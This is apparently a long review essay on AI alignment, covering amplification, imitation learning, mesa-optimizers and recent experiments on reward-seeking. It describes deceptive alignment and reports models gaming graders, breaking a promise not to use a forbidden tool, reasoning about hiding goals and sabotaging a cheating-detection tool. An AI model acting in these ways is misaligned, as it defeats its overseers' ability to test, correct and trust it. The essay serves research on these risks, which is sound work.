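Language models have since made it possible to use many more workers. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. A separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, made each move. Each call received only the general strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned the next move and the new position.

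If a model makes a mistake once in a thousand moves, its chance of completing the puzzle without an error is less than one in 10⁴⁵⁵. Meyerson and colleagues therefore asked for several answers to each step, until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability p and there is only one plausible wrong answer, the vote is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

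With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion steps, so the chance of a perfect solution rises to 99.9 per cent. The system did solve the puzzle perfectly. The method needs small steps because the votes have to match exactly. If each worker had to make 10,000 moves, only about one attempt in 22,000 would have no errors.

The formula assumes that different answers go wrong independently. In a preliminary test that ran 10,000 steps twice, no step was wrong both times. But one step in the final run needed 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues threw away very long or badly formatted answers, and found that mistakes were more likely to coincide when they kept them.

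This is the clearest demonstration that a reliable whole can come from unreliable parts, but it does not meet Yudkowsky's challenge. Meyerson and colleagues put the strategy in every prompt and decided in advance what counted as a step. They say their experiment therefore tests only whether models can carry out instructions, not whether they can have insights. The small models are much like the workers in the Chinese Room Bureaucracy, except that people already understood the whole procedure and could check the result. Voting would also lower accuracy on any step that the models usually get wrong. If each answer is right 40 per cent of the time, voting with k = 3 reduces that to 23 per cent.

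### Models that call themselves

Other systems let the model decide how to split the work. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) stored a very long text outside the model and let the model write code to examine it. The model could divide the text into pieces and call itself or a smaller model on each one. This method handled texts more than ten times as long as the model could normally take in. Across several long-text tasks, GPT-5 did a median of 26 per cent better with this method than when it repeatedly summarized what it had read.

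These systems resemble HCH, since a model gets help from copies of itself or of a smaller model. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a strict form of this. The model opens a separate workspace for a subproblem, and that workspace can open others. Each workspace returns only its final answer, so the copy that receives the answer never gets the reasoning behind it. This keeps each piece of work small, but an overseer who saw only what that copy receives would miss any mistake or bad motive in the hidden reasoning.

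The gains that Zhang and colleagues measured come mostly from handling long inputs. A document may be too long for one model even if every page is easy to understand, whereas Hessian-free optimization is hard because of its ideas. GPT-5 passed the pieces to the smaller, weaker GPT-5 mini, but GPT-5 itself decided how to split the work and combined the results. The experiments therefore support factored cognition for searching and combining information, but provide little evidence about whether models can together understand a concept that none of them could learn alone.

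### When more workers make things worse

Experiments have confirmed that the structure of a task affects how well teams of AI agents perform. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, keeping the tools, instructions and total computation the same. On financial analysis, which divides into separate questions, a team with a central coordinator scored 80.8 per cent higher than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the earlier ones, every kind of team scored 39 to 70 per cent lower than a single agent.

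One agent can remember everything it has done, while a team has to compress its knowledge into messages and loses some of it. Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent could already solve more than about 45 per cent of a task. This could be a serious problem for amplification, which needs the group to outperform its best member in every round. But their teams had to share a fixed amount of computation, while Christiano's groups may use far more than a single copy because distillation is supposed to make up for the extra computation later. The result shows that splitting work is often inefficient, but it doesn't rule out a group doing better with more computation.

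*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) bears on the argument about identical copies. All its agents ran on the same model, so they had no competing careers or departments. As the team grew, performance rose at first, then fell because agents repeated each other's work and followed conflicting lines of reasoning. The amount of text they processed grew with the square of the number of agents. This supports Wentworth's view that coordination is difficult even when everyone wants the same thing.

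*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) gives some support to Shah. Its title refers to a classic book which warned that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The experiments found a similar pattern in AI teams that communicated freely, but suggested that structured coordination could limit the overhead. Teaching every copy a good procedure may therefore help a great deal, though these teams were much smaller than the groups Shah had in mind.

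The agents that wrote Resolution's 600,000-line proof in 2026 did much harder intellectual work than any of these teams. But they were also much more capable than Yudkowsky's day-long workers, and they started from a detailed plan that a researcher had helped write. A proof checker could reject any wrong piece, which gave them the outside measure that Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo had and amplification lacked. Their success shows that a large group of capable models can complete a difficult project when someone has an overall plan and a machine can check the parts.

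Coordination also affects how far mistakes spread. Kim and colleagues estimated that teams whose members worked separately amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator who checked the work before combining it. The coordinator knew the team's goal, but nobody in the Chinese Room Bureaucracy knows the overall goal. Checking each small piece there would catch a wrong sum but miss a harmful purpose that appears only when the pieces are combined. None of these experiments tested whether team members would notice such a purpose.

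## Does imitating good people produce a good system?

A worker who discovers a harmful purpose will object only if they are decent. In amplification, the workers are models trained to do what a person would do, so whether they object depends heavily on how much of that person's character they reproduce.

In his 2018 critique on MIRI's blog, Yudkowsky granted that an exact imitation of Christiano would be as trustworthy as Christiano himself. He trusted Christiano enough to hand him the keys to the universe and expect them back later. An AI trained to maximize Christiano's approval would not deserve the same trust, because it might deceive him to win his approval. Exact imitation also removes the X-and-only-X problem. If Christiano would never hide a transmitter in a program that solves Rubik's Cube, neither would his exact copy, and nobody would have to search the program for one.

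Cohen and Hutter make a similar argument about extinction. No human has ever gained control over all of humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they did. An AI that did both would therefore be a very poor imitation of any person, and easy to tell from one. The argument's weakness is that the AI might be impossible to tell from a person until it seizes control, when its developers can no longer correct it. Cohen and Hutter need the imitation to stay accurate in situations that the training data did not cover, which they expect of an advanced learner.

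### Copying takes more skill than winning

Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could safely build an exact imitator. A person is far more intelligent than a pocket calculator but cannot imitate one without pencil and paper, because the imitator needs all the calculator's abilities in addition to their own. He made the same point about Shusaku, a nineteenth-century Japanese Go master. A program can beat Shusaku just by playing good moves, but to fool a scholar of his games it has to play the moves he would have chosen, including the bad ones.

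By the same reasoning, an AI that could pass for human under the most expert questioning would probably be more intelligent than any human. Developers who planned to rely on exact imitation would then face a gap, perhaps a long one, between the first dangerous AI and the first AI able to imitate people exactly. The imitator would also be extremely powerful and not yet aligned, since imitation was supposed to align it. Yudkowsky thought developers would have to isolate it so strictly that it could not even choose which questions to put to real people. That would limit active learning, which saves human effort by choosing questions well.

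Yudkowsky (2023) applied the argument to language models soon after GPT-4 appeared. Developers first train such a model to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* argues that this training could make the model more intelligent than the people who wrote the text, which many people had assumed was impossible. Its example is a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The person writing the page picks 89 and 97, multiplies them and writes down 8,633, 89, 97. The model meets 8,633 first and has to factor it to predict the rest. Similarly, people make mistakes without trying, but a predictor has to work out which mistake a particular person is about to make. A system that could do this might play the person convincingly, as an actress plays a part, without sharing the person's limits.

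Yudkowsky also wrote that GPT's task is harder than being a human, and critics objected. One pointed out that human brains also make predictions, for example about signals from the eyes, and that predicting those signals perfectly would be just as hard. In the comments under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky agreed that his claim would be false if it compared perfect performance on both tasks. He had only meant to answer people who thought that imitation must stop at the human level. He is right that it need not stop there, but his argument is about what training rewards, and a real model may never come close to earning the full reward.

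Christiano pressed this point with a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but in a strong code. Perfect play would require breaking the code, which in a sense is harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem, yet anyone can win a third of the games by guessing. He was more interested in where a model's useful ability comes from. Someone could ask a model to predict how a news story will end, or to predict the reasoning of a person thinking the story through step by step. If the second method gives better answers, some of the model's ability comes from copying human steps of thought, which lead it to correct conclusions for the same reasons they lead people there. Christiano expected AI to transform the world long before models could predict so well that those steps stopped helping.

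### Three kinds of inexact copy

If exact copies are out of reach, developers have to accept errors, and Yudkowsky argued that the kind of error matters more than the amount. Suppose the imitator's program matches the person's in 999 lines out of 1,000. A random slip in the remaining line may crash the program, but a line chosen by a hostile AI may create a security hole. Similarity in raw output therefore gives very little protection, because it measures the size of the difference and not its effect.

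An imitation exactly like Christiano but with an IQ five points lower would be much safer. It might write a slower program for solving the cube, but it would have no more reason than Christiano to hide a transmitter inside. Yudkowsky thought this would be a fairly good guarantee if the developers knew for certain that the copy differed in no other way.

He placed no trust in an imitation that only passes the Turing test, meaning that a human judge cannot tell it from a person. The test rules out only differences that people can detect, and he most feared harms that people would not detect.

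Developers would like a model that imitates good people and differs from them only in being a little less intelligent, but they do not know how to train for that. Training a model to predict text makes its output more like what people write, and training it on people's ratings makes its output look right to a judge. Neither method measures whether the model's remaining errors are harmless.

### Imitations of imitations

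After the first round, amplification needs imitations of groups whose members are themselves imitations. Yudkowsky used D for whatever degree of imperfection the scheme allows. A D-imitation is a copy of a person with that degree of error, and a DD-imitation is an equally imperfect copy of an amplified group of D-imitations. He said that amplification would begin to interest him as a practical plan if he believed all of the following:

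- developers can build AI capable of learning D-imitations and DD-imitations before someone else's unaligned AI ends the world;
- both kinds of imitation reliably keep the goodness of the people they copy;
- groups of them are capable enough for a "pivotal act", a feat large enough to protect the world from unsafe AI, and their members' good character governs what the group does;
- developers have some way to get faithful imitations out of an AI that powerful.

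He saw two ways to meet the last condition. Developers might be able to trust a single powerful AI to imitate people faithfully, but he asked why, in that case, they could not use the same method to align a powerful AI directly. Or they might combine many untrustworthy AIs and use samples of real human behaviour to remove the bad ones, which raises the separate question of how many samples they would need. Yudkowsky already thought that finding 100 people trustworthy enough to copy was a lot to ask.

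He thought copying less impressive people would not help much. Even an imitation of someone with an IQ of 90, working for one day, would have to remain generally intelligent and decent as part of an enormous bureaucracy. He thought an AI that could learn this could also slip harmful things past its developers.

### Errors that cost only competence

Christiano's plan did not depend on perfect copies, but he wanted their errors to make the system only less competent, not malicious. The plan tolerates any number of honest mistakes, such as an employee misreading a contract, as long as training never produces a system that would deceive on purpose, as an employee does in forging one. He relied on informed oversight and the techniques for worst-case reliability to prevent that.

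This escapes the dilemma but gives up the feature that had attracted Yudkowsky, safety through resemblance to a good person. Safety now depends on the overseer's ability to detect harmful optimization, and the experiments on oversight give only limited evidence of that ability. Imitation still has some value in Christiano's scheme, because a model trained to reproduce an answer is not rewarded for making a false answer more persuasive than the original.

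### The characters in a language model

Language models allow a partial test of the argument. Developers first train a base model on human text. They then turn it into an assistant through post-training, which uses example conversations, human ratings and reinforcement learning on tasks with correct answers.

A base model learns to imitate the liars, murderers and fictional world-conquering machines in its training text as well as the good people. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, compare it to an author who can write many characters, and suggest that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In one example, they wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, including words about hiding a secret goal. The model then wrote that the goal was to make paperclips, a stock example in stories about AI takeover. They consider it extremely implausible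 that post-training had rewarded this goal, so the model probably took it from those stories. They recommend adding stories about admirable AIs to the training data.

Some evidence suggests that the Assistant remains a character of this kind after post-training. Training a model to write insecure code when nobody asked for it can make it express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. The same code does not have this effect if the training examples include a request for insecure code. This makes sense if training changes which character the model portrays, since a person who secretly sabotages code is probably malicious, while a person who writes bad code on request is only following instructions. In one setting, researchers compared the internal features of a base model and its post-trained version and found that fewer than one per cent were specific to the post-trained version.

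But the Assistant's preferences also appear when the model should be imitating someone else. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to toss a coin. If it landed heads, the user would ask a harmless question about dice, and if it landed tails, they would ask for a program for poisoning a city's water supply. When the model continued the message, it gave "heads" a probability of 88 per cent and "tails" one per cent. Across many versions of the test, the base model typically gave each about 50 per cent, as an accurate imitator of people tossing coins should.

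Marks and colleagues describe two extreme interpretations. In one, the network is like a "shoggoth", an alien creature with its own preferences that wears the Assistant as a mask. In the other, the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no preferences, and the character's traits leak into other text. They do not think the evidence settles the matter. Post-training grew substantially in 2025 without making their account noticeably less useful, though they think much larger amounts could weaken it. A reader of *The Persona Selection Model* considered the effect of more post-training especially important, and pointed to the scenario *AI 2027*, in which reinforcement learning eventually uses more computing power than the original training on text.

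Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety*, gives another reason to expect some human character to survive. Natural selection favoured animals that passed on their genes, but the animals had no concept of genetic fitness that could become a motive. A model trained on human text already represents ideas such as goodness, so post-training can build on them. Carlsmith also notes that developers have not found it very hard to produce reasonably human-like assistants. This is evidence against thoroughly alien motives in current models, but much weaker evidence about models that learn mainly from results.

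### Measuring the likeness

The largest direct measurement found that post-training makes models less like people. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. They measured how much probability each model gave to what each participant did, using the logarithmic loss that theorists use to score forecasters. Base models predicted the responses better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. On average, models trained to follow instructions were 0.11 standard deviations worse than their base models, and models trained to reason were 0.14 worse.

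These gaps are small, but they have grown in one family of models, the openly available Chinese series Qwen. For its instruction-following versions, the gap was 0.02 in the second generation, 0.04 in version 2.5, 0.13 in the third generation and 0.16 in version 3.5. Meanwhile, the base models became better at predicting people. After post-training, the models' most likely answers matched participants' answers less often, so the models had not simply become more confident about the same guesses.

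Writing shows a similar shift. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compares three continuations of the same opening passage, written by a person, a base model and that model's post-trained version. In every domain, the human text shared the most wording with a large collection of ordinary writing, and the post-trained model's text shared the least.

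A model can become less human-like without becoming less good. Binz and colleagues found some of the largest gaps in reasoning tasks, where people make systematic mistakes that developers deliberately train models to avoid. Avoiding those mistakes is an improvement, and the experiments did not measure decency. The results matter more for Yudkowsky's guarantee, which requires a faithful copy of one trustworthy person. Telling the models facts about individual participants, such as age, nationality and education, made almost no difference to how well the models predicted those individuals.

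But this loss is not inevitable. A model called Centaur, further trained on human responses from an earlier collection, improved by 0.28 standard deviations on experiments it had never seen. Developers could therefore aim for likeness to humans in post-training, but they now train mostly for correct and helpful answers.

### Going beyond the people copied

Some researchers would like developers to aim for imitation. *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment* (Cole Wyeth, 2025) proposes a faithful simulation of a human. Developers could run it faster as computers improved, which would give them an effectively superhuman alignment researcher they had good reason to trust. One critic replied that imitation might capture a person at a single moment but probably not how that person learns over weeks and months, so the simulation would fall far behind other AI.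 Developers could add a separate way to learn, but the new learning might change the simulated person's values, and the argument that pure imitation is safe would no longer apply.

Byrnes develops this objection in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. He agrees that AI trained by imitation is not ruthless by default, because the people it imitates are not. But he asks whether millions of language models, sealed in a simulated world for thousands of years, would build up science and industry as people did. Something would have to decide which new ideas to keep. He expects errors to accumulate if ideas are not chosen by their results, and the influence of the original human text to fade with each century if they are. He expects this whether superintelligence comes from language models or from some other design.

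A reader objected that people invented science while keeping their social instincts, so a good enough imitation of how people learn might keep those instincts too. Byrnes answered that a language model can imitate someone before and after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics, but it can't imitate the learning that happens during that month, at least not in a way that would carry over to an unfamiliar subject.

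Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, once publicly defended lightly tuning models that imitate people. He believed that the danger in a language model comes from reinforcement and that a model trained on text merely simulates people. He thought a little extra training could turn such a model into a superhuman helper while keeping it close to a safe simulator. He later decided that he had failed to ask what superhuman usefulness requires. A system that does original research will meet unforeseen obstacles, and it can overcome them only if it chooses actions for their consequences. Models had been useful without much of this goal-directedness, and he had assumed that more capable ones would be too.

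Gillen also stopped judging how dangerous a system is by how much reinforcement it received in training, because he thinks any two systems that can do the same superhuman research must both contain this kind of planning, however they were trained. He still thinks that a simulation faithful to how a person thinks would share that person's goals. But he does not expect anyone to build one, because keeping it faithful while it learned and reflected in new situations would reduce its competence too much.

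One reader replied that a model may be able to pursue different goals in different contexts without having a single goal that it pursues everywhere. Gillen considered this unstable, since someone who does not care about money on Tuesdays, for example, will be annoyed about it on Wednesday and try to change. Another reader doubted that superhuman ability was needed, citing an estimate that copies of a future model could do 1.8 million years of human-level work in 2.4 months. Gillen answered that if the copies were real researchers with their own goals, somebody would have to persuade them to work on alignment. If they were not, they would need people to direct them, and few people can direct alignment research.

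His argument gives good reason to expect planning in any system that can do original research, but less reason to expect the planning to serve bad ends. People plan too, and decent people keep their plans within limits they care about. Whether a model keeps such limits depends on which goals its later training gives it.

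## Do trained models take on the goals they are trained for?

Developers cannot write a goal directly into a neural network, so any goal it has is a by-product of training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case in which researchers rewarded a game-playing program for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. During training, running to the right earned exactly as much reward as getting the coin. The program learned to run to the right, and it kept doing so after the researchers moved the coin.

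A model's learned goal is the result it actually pursues. Here, "pursues" means only that the model adjusts its actions as circumstances change so that they keep producing that result. Suppose developers train a model to write software, and an automated grader scores each attempt by running some tests. The model might come to pursue what the developers intended, a high score from the grader, or something unrelated to either.

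| What the model pursues | When the tests are good | When it could fool the tests | When nobody is testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working software, as intended | Writes working software | Writes working software | Writes working software |
| The grader's approval | Writes working software | Fools the tests | Hard to predict |
| An unrelated goal, such as control of more computers | Writes working software, if it understands that low scores would lead the developers to change it | Fools the tests if that serves its goal | Acts on its own goal when it can |

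All three models write working software when the tests are good, so good scores there cannot tell the developers which one they have.

### From daemons to learned optimizers

Yudkowsky worried about unrelated goals well before large language models existed. On Arbital he used the name "optimization daemon" for an unwanted goal-seeker that arises inside a search for something else. A strong enough search over programs may find a program that runs its own search toward a different goal.

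Evan Hubinger and four co-authors developed the idea in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). They call a system an optimizer if it searches possible actions or plans for one that scores highly on an objective represented inside it. Training is an optimizer because it searches for model parameters that give high scores. They call a trained model that also works by searching a mesa-optimizer, using a Greek word they chose as the opposite of "meta". Its objective may differ from the one the training signal rewards. They use "inner alignment", as distinct from outer alignment, to mean making the two objectives match.

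Their argument starts from the fact that training selects by results. It strengthens whatever was active in the model when the reward was high, without comparing the model's objective with the developers'. A model can learn a separate habit for each of a few fixed tasks, but thousands of varied tasks would require too many habits, so a compact, general procedure for choosing actions has an advantage. Many different objectives could drive such a procedure and still score equally well on the training tasks.

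Hubinger and his co-authors thought the most dangerous case was a model that scores well because it understands its situation. They called this deceptive alignment and said it requires the model to care about what happens after its next adjustment, know that its developers are selecting it by some standard, and expect the threat of adjustment to end eventually.

For example, suppose a model values doing A, its developers reward B, and it expects 100 training tasks followed by 10,000 tasks after deployment. If it does A immediately, training soon changes it into a model that does B, so it does A only a few times. If it does B for the 100 training tasks, it can then do A 10,000 times. The same goal, which is unrelated to what the developers reward, leads the model to behave well in training and badly after deployment.

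None of these steps is certain. Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reward need not become a model's goal. The training procedure uses reward to decide which parameters to change, and a model can collect a great deal of it without any internal concept of reward. *Physics of RL* points out that, in the extreme case, the model could memorize a good action for every training situation. Deceptive alignment also requires the model to acquire the wrong goal before it understands that it is in training. If it already pursues what its developers intended by then, understanding its situation gives it no motive to deceive them.

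### Evolution and selective breeding

Yudkowsky's main evidence for the argument is human evolution. Over hundreds of millions of years, natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves. The standard was simple and never changed, but people do not want to maximize copies of their genes. They want food, sex, friendship and status, which used to go together with having surviving children. Once people had contraception, many chose sex without children. Yudkowsky concluded in 2022 that selecting very hard for one exact thing does not by itself produce a mind that wants that thing.

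Christiano answered that natural selection is a fairly weak analogy for machine learning, because developers can shape training deliberately. He preferred the analogy of animal breeding. He thought that people bred to be friendly and willing to accept correction would quite likely turn out that way, at least across the present range of human behaviour. If the cleverest of the friendly people kept running the breeding programme carefully, he thought it might not break down until people's abilities were very far beyond those of anyone alive.

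Yudkowsky praised the essay in which Christiano wrote this, but MIRI did not publish a reply to the breeding argument. A reader of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, complained that neither the book nor its online supplement answered the argument. A MIRI staff member then offered a personal answer, warning that neither Yudkowsky nor Soares had seen it.

The staff member answered that selection controls only the traits it acts on. Deer have trouble telling orange from green, so selection for hiding from deer left tigers free to be a bright orange that people easily see against green undergrowth. Breeders who wanted flat-faced dogs got pugs and bulldogs that struggle to breathe, even though they started with an animal they knew well and could change only so far. The staff member thought AI developers start with something much stranger and do not know which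 traits their tests fail to detect. A great many systems besides the intended one could pass the same tests.

A critic objected that the number of shapes is not what matters, because training strongly favours simple functions. Neural networks can represent an enormous number of functions that fit their training data and go wrong elsewhere, but far more settings of a network's numbers produce a simple function than any particular complicated one. Developers can also supply billions of examples, which no dog breeder could. The critic agreed that AI was very dangerous, but thought the real difficulty was that nobody knows which examples would make the intended behaviour the simplest fit. The staff member accepted that training favours simple functions but thought the effect too weak to rely on, and wanted developers to carry the burden of proof.

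The critic's point changes which wrong goal one should expect. If training favours simple functions, an elaborate unrelated goal seems less likely. But human raters and automated graders make mistakes, so "do whatever scores well" fits every training example, while "do what the developers intended" doesn't fit the ones that were graded wrongly. Even if training strongly favours simplicity, then, there is still reason to expect models that seek approval.

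### What each side expected

MIRI's researchers mostly predicted that trained models would end up with goals unrelated to the ones they were trained for. Bensinger and colleagues, for example, compare such a model to a tiger that learns to avoid the whip without coming to care about its keeper. They expect a superintelligent AI to want things that merely correlated with high scores in training, much as people want sweet food.

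Christiano took that danger seriously, but in *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) he described a future in which AI systems pursue good measurements. Automated companies and security systems keep every report and camera image looking good. People train away the deceptions they discover, so only undetected ones remain, and eventually the systems control the cameras. He thought developers might still get models that pursue the intended goal if they added techniques aimed at the worst case.

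The difference affects how much warning people can expect. Models that seek approval will probably cheat whenever they can get away with it, even in small ways and while they are still weak. A model that has an unrelated goal and understands its situation well has reason to avoid suspicious behavior until it can succeed.

### Training for the worst case

Christiano hoped to rule out rare but malign behaviour with adversarial training, verification and transparency. Adversarial training fails if the system that searches for bad inputs cannot produce the input that triggers the behaviour. Suppose a model behaves well until it sees the two prime factors of a particular 617-digit number. If nobody can factor the number during training, no adversary can show the model that input. The example is artificial, but a model might also behave well until it sees convincing evidence that its developers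 have lost control of it, and such evidence is hard to fake.

Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* develops Christiano's way around this. The adversary no longer has to produce an input. It only has to describe a kind of input, such as "any message that contains the factors". The overseer then estimates

risk = P(an input of this kind occurs) × P(the model behaves unacceptably, given such an input).

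If one input in 10,000 is of this kind and the model would misbehave on half of them, the risk is one in 20,000 for each input. Developers can train the model to lower that number without having the factors. But the overseer has to work out what the model would do with an input that nobody can give it, which requires understanding the model's internal computation. The relaxed method therefore replaces the problem of finding bad inputs with one of transparency.

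Verification covers a whole range of inputs with one proof. Suppose part of a network computes 2a − b and triggers some action only if the result is above 2. If a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, the result must lie between 0.5 and 1.1, so no input in that range can trigger the action. But such limits can become wider than necessary when developers pass them through many layers. If two later parts of the network each carry the same number x, between 0 and 1, and the next part subtracts one from the other, the answer is always 0, but a method that tracks only the limits gives a range from −1 to 1. After dozens of layers, the limits may be too wide to rule out anything.

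The argument therefore depends mostly on transparency, and two leading research teams have recently scaled back their ambitions for it. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks to problems where it could measure its progress. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar change at Anthropic. His team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how networks work. It now prioritises work likely to help with safety at once or within 6 to 18 months, including detecting misbehaviour that a model does not mention in its written reasoning.

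Part of the reason is that written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. His team also has real incidents to investigate, including attacks by AI systems on people's computers and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Tools that help explain an incident afterwards are useful, but relaxed adversarial training requires predicting what a model would do in a situation that has never occurred.

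### Cheating that turns into something worse

Until recently both sides argued mostly from analogy. Researchers can now train a model in a known way and observe how it behaves in other situations. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) examines what else a model learns when it learns to cheat.

The researchers started with a pretrained model and gave it information about ways to cheat on programming tests, usually by training it on documents that described them. They then ran reinforcement learning in some of the coding environments that Anthropic had used to train its real models, choosing ones where cheating was possible. As expected, the model learned to cheat. At about the same time, it began to misbehave in ways that had earned it no reward, such as cooperating with malicious users and reasoning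 about harmful goals. When the researchers asked about its goals, it reasoned about hiding them about half the time. When they had it work on the code for their own project, it tried 12 per cent of the time to weaken a tool for detecting cheating.

Ordinary safety training on conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. Safety training on more varied situations helped. Inoculation prompting, in which the developers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, also helped. The model still cheated, but most of its other misbehaviour disappeared.

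The sabotage is hard to explain as pure reward-seeking, because nothing rewarded it. A better explanation is that a model that cheats against its instructions also takes on other traits of a dishonest character, as in the experiments on insecure code. When the instructions permit the cheating, it no longer implies a bad character. The result is a mild version of what MIRI predicted, because training produced aims that the developers neither wanted nor rewarded. But the aims came from human ideas about villains, and one sentence of instructions prevented most of them. The researchers also made the cheating easier for the model to find by describing it in advance.

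### Siding with the grader

A model that seeks approval and one that pursues the intended goal behave alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI made models believe that the grader rewarded something other than what the developers wanted.

They could not simply state the grader's preferences in a prompt, because capable models suspect a trap. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, told of such a conflict, treated it as a test and wrote the code that the user would prefer. The researchers instead trained each model on invented news articles, textbooks and academic papers written as though the claims were true. One copy of the model read documents in which graders reward a certain way of writing loops while another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the alternative. A second copy read documents with the preferences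 reversed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the work, defines the result as

grader gap = how often the model writes the first style when the grader prefers it and the other authority does not − how often it does so when their preferences are reversed.

The comparison rules out some innocent explanations. For example, if the documents merely made one style of loop more familiar, they would do so in both copies, and the gap would stay near zero. The researchers also measured three models they had trained to flatter the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short programming tasks, each model's gaps favoured the authority it had learned to flatter.

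They then applied it to copies of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run that aimed only at ability and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later copies sided with the grader more than earlier ones. The gap changed little when the conflict was between two other authorities, such as the user and a fictional European regulation, so the training had not simply made the model more obedient to everybody.

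In one test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool, then found that it could not finish the task without it. A late copy of o3 broke its promise 87 per cent of the time if its documents taught that graders reward finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and 9 per cent of the time if they taught the reverse. For an early copy, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

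The late copy already broke its promise at a rate close to this 87 per cent before it read any of the documents. The documents mostly changed how honest it became when it believed that graders reward honesty. This is a problem for honesty tests, because a model that is honest only when it expects a reward for it will do well on them.

In other tests, late copies sometimes stated their reasons. In one, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that a grader would reward even ones. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. On tests designed to bring out such reasoning, two copies of o3 mentioned the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but acted to please it in 39 to 42 per cent, so relying on the written reasoning would have missed some of these cases.

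An important limit of the measurement, which Højmark and colleagues acknowledge, is that the grader gap is large whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal from adjustment. The experiment is good evidence that this run moved o3 away from the intended goal, but it cannot show whether o3 moved towards approval or towards an unrelated goal that approval happened to serve. Christiano and MIRI could each cite the result in support of their view. The simplest reading favours Christiano's account, since the model's written reasoning was about graders and the researchers report no further aim behind it.

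The result may also depend on how developers train a model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published copies from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and did not find the effect. This is evidence against the idea that any reinforcement learning on checkable tasks turns a model into a reward-seeker. It does not overturn the o3 result, because it was one person's project on a training course and Olmo's training differs from o3's in many ways.

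Training that rewards cheating seems to push models strongly toward siding with graders. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, had trained the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat. On one feature of coding style, its grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second model that Redwood had trained to cheat, based on Kimi K2.5, showed a much smaller change, which matched Redwood's impression that it had learned cheating less thoroughly. The tests covered only coding style, which has nothing to do with cheating, so the models had learned something broader than particular tricks.

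More capable models can also fail an alignment test while trying to pass it, because they can be wrong about what a grader rewards. In tests at the end of a training run aimed at improving capabilities, OpenAI found that a model could correctly recognize an alignment test but conclude that it rewarded following every instruction, when it actually rewarded refusing dangerous ones. The reasoning was sometimes so elaborate that the researchers could not tell whether the model believed it was being tested.

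### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

The usual way to correct a wrong goal is to train in more varied situations. If the coin appears in a new place every time, running to the right no longer reliably reaches it, so the program has to learn to go to the coin. More variety may not correct a model that predicts what the grader will score highly and does that, because this strategy gets high scores wherever there is a grader.

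*Physics of RL* puts this into a simple mathematical model. In each attempt at a task, the AI either reasons about what will score well or uses a rule that suits only that kind of task. Let p be the share of attempts that involve reasoning about the score. In the most basic version of such a model,

rate of change of ln(p / (1 − p)) = average reward with such reasoning − average reward without it.

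Suppose p starts at one in 10,000, and reasoning about the score earns 0.1 more than the local rule until the rule catches up after 30 units of training. The odds grow by a factor of e³, or about 20, so the model ends up reasoning about the score in about one attempt in 500. Now suppose developers divide the same training among ten kinds of task. Each local rule gets a tenth of the practice and needs 300 units to catch up. If reasoning about the score carries over completely between kinds of task, it gets practice in all ten and appears in half of all attempts after about 92 units.

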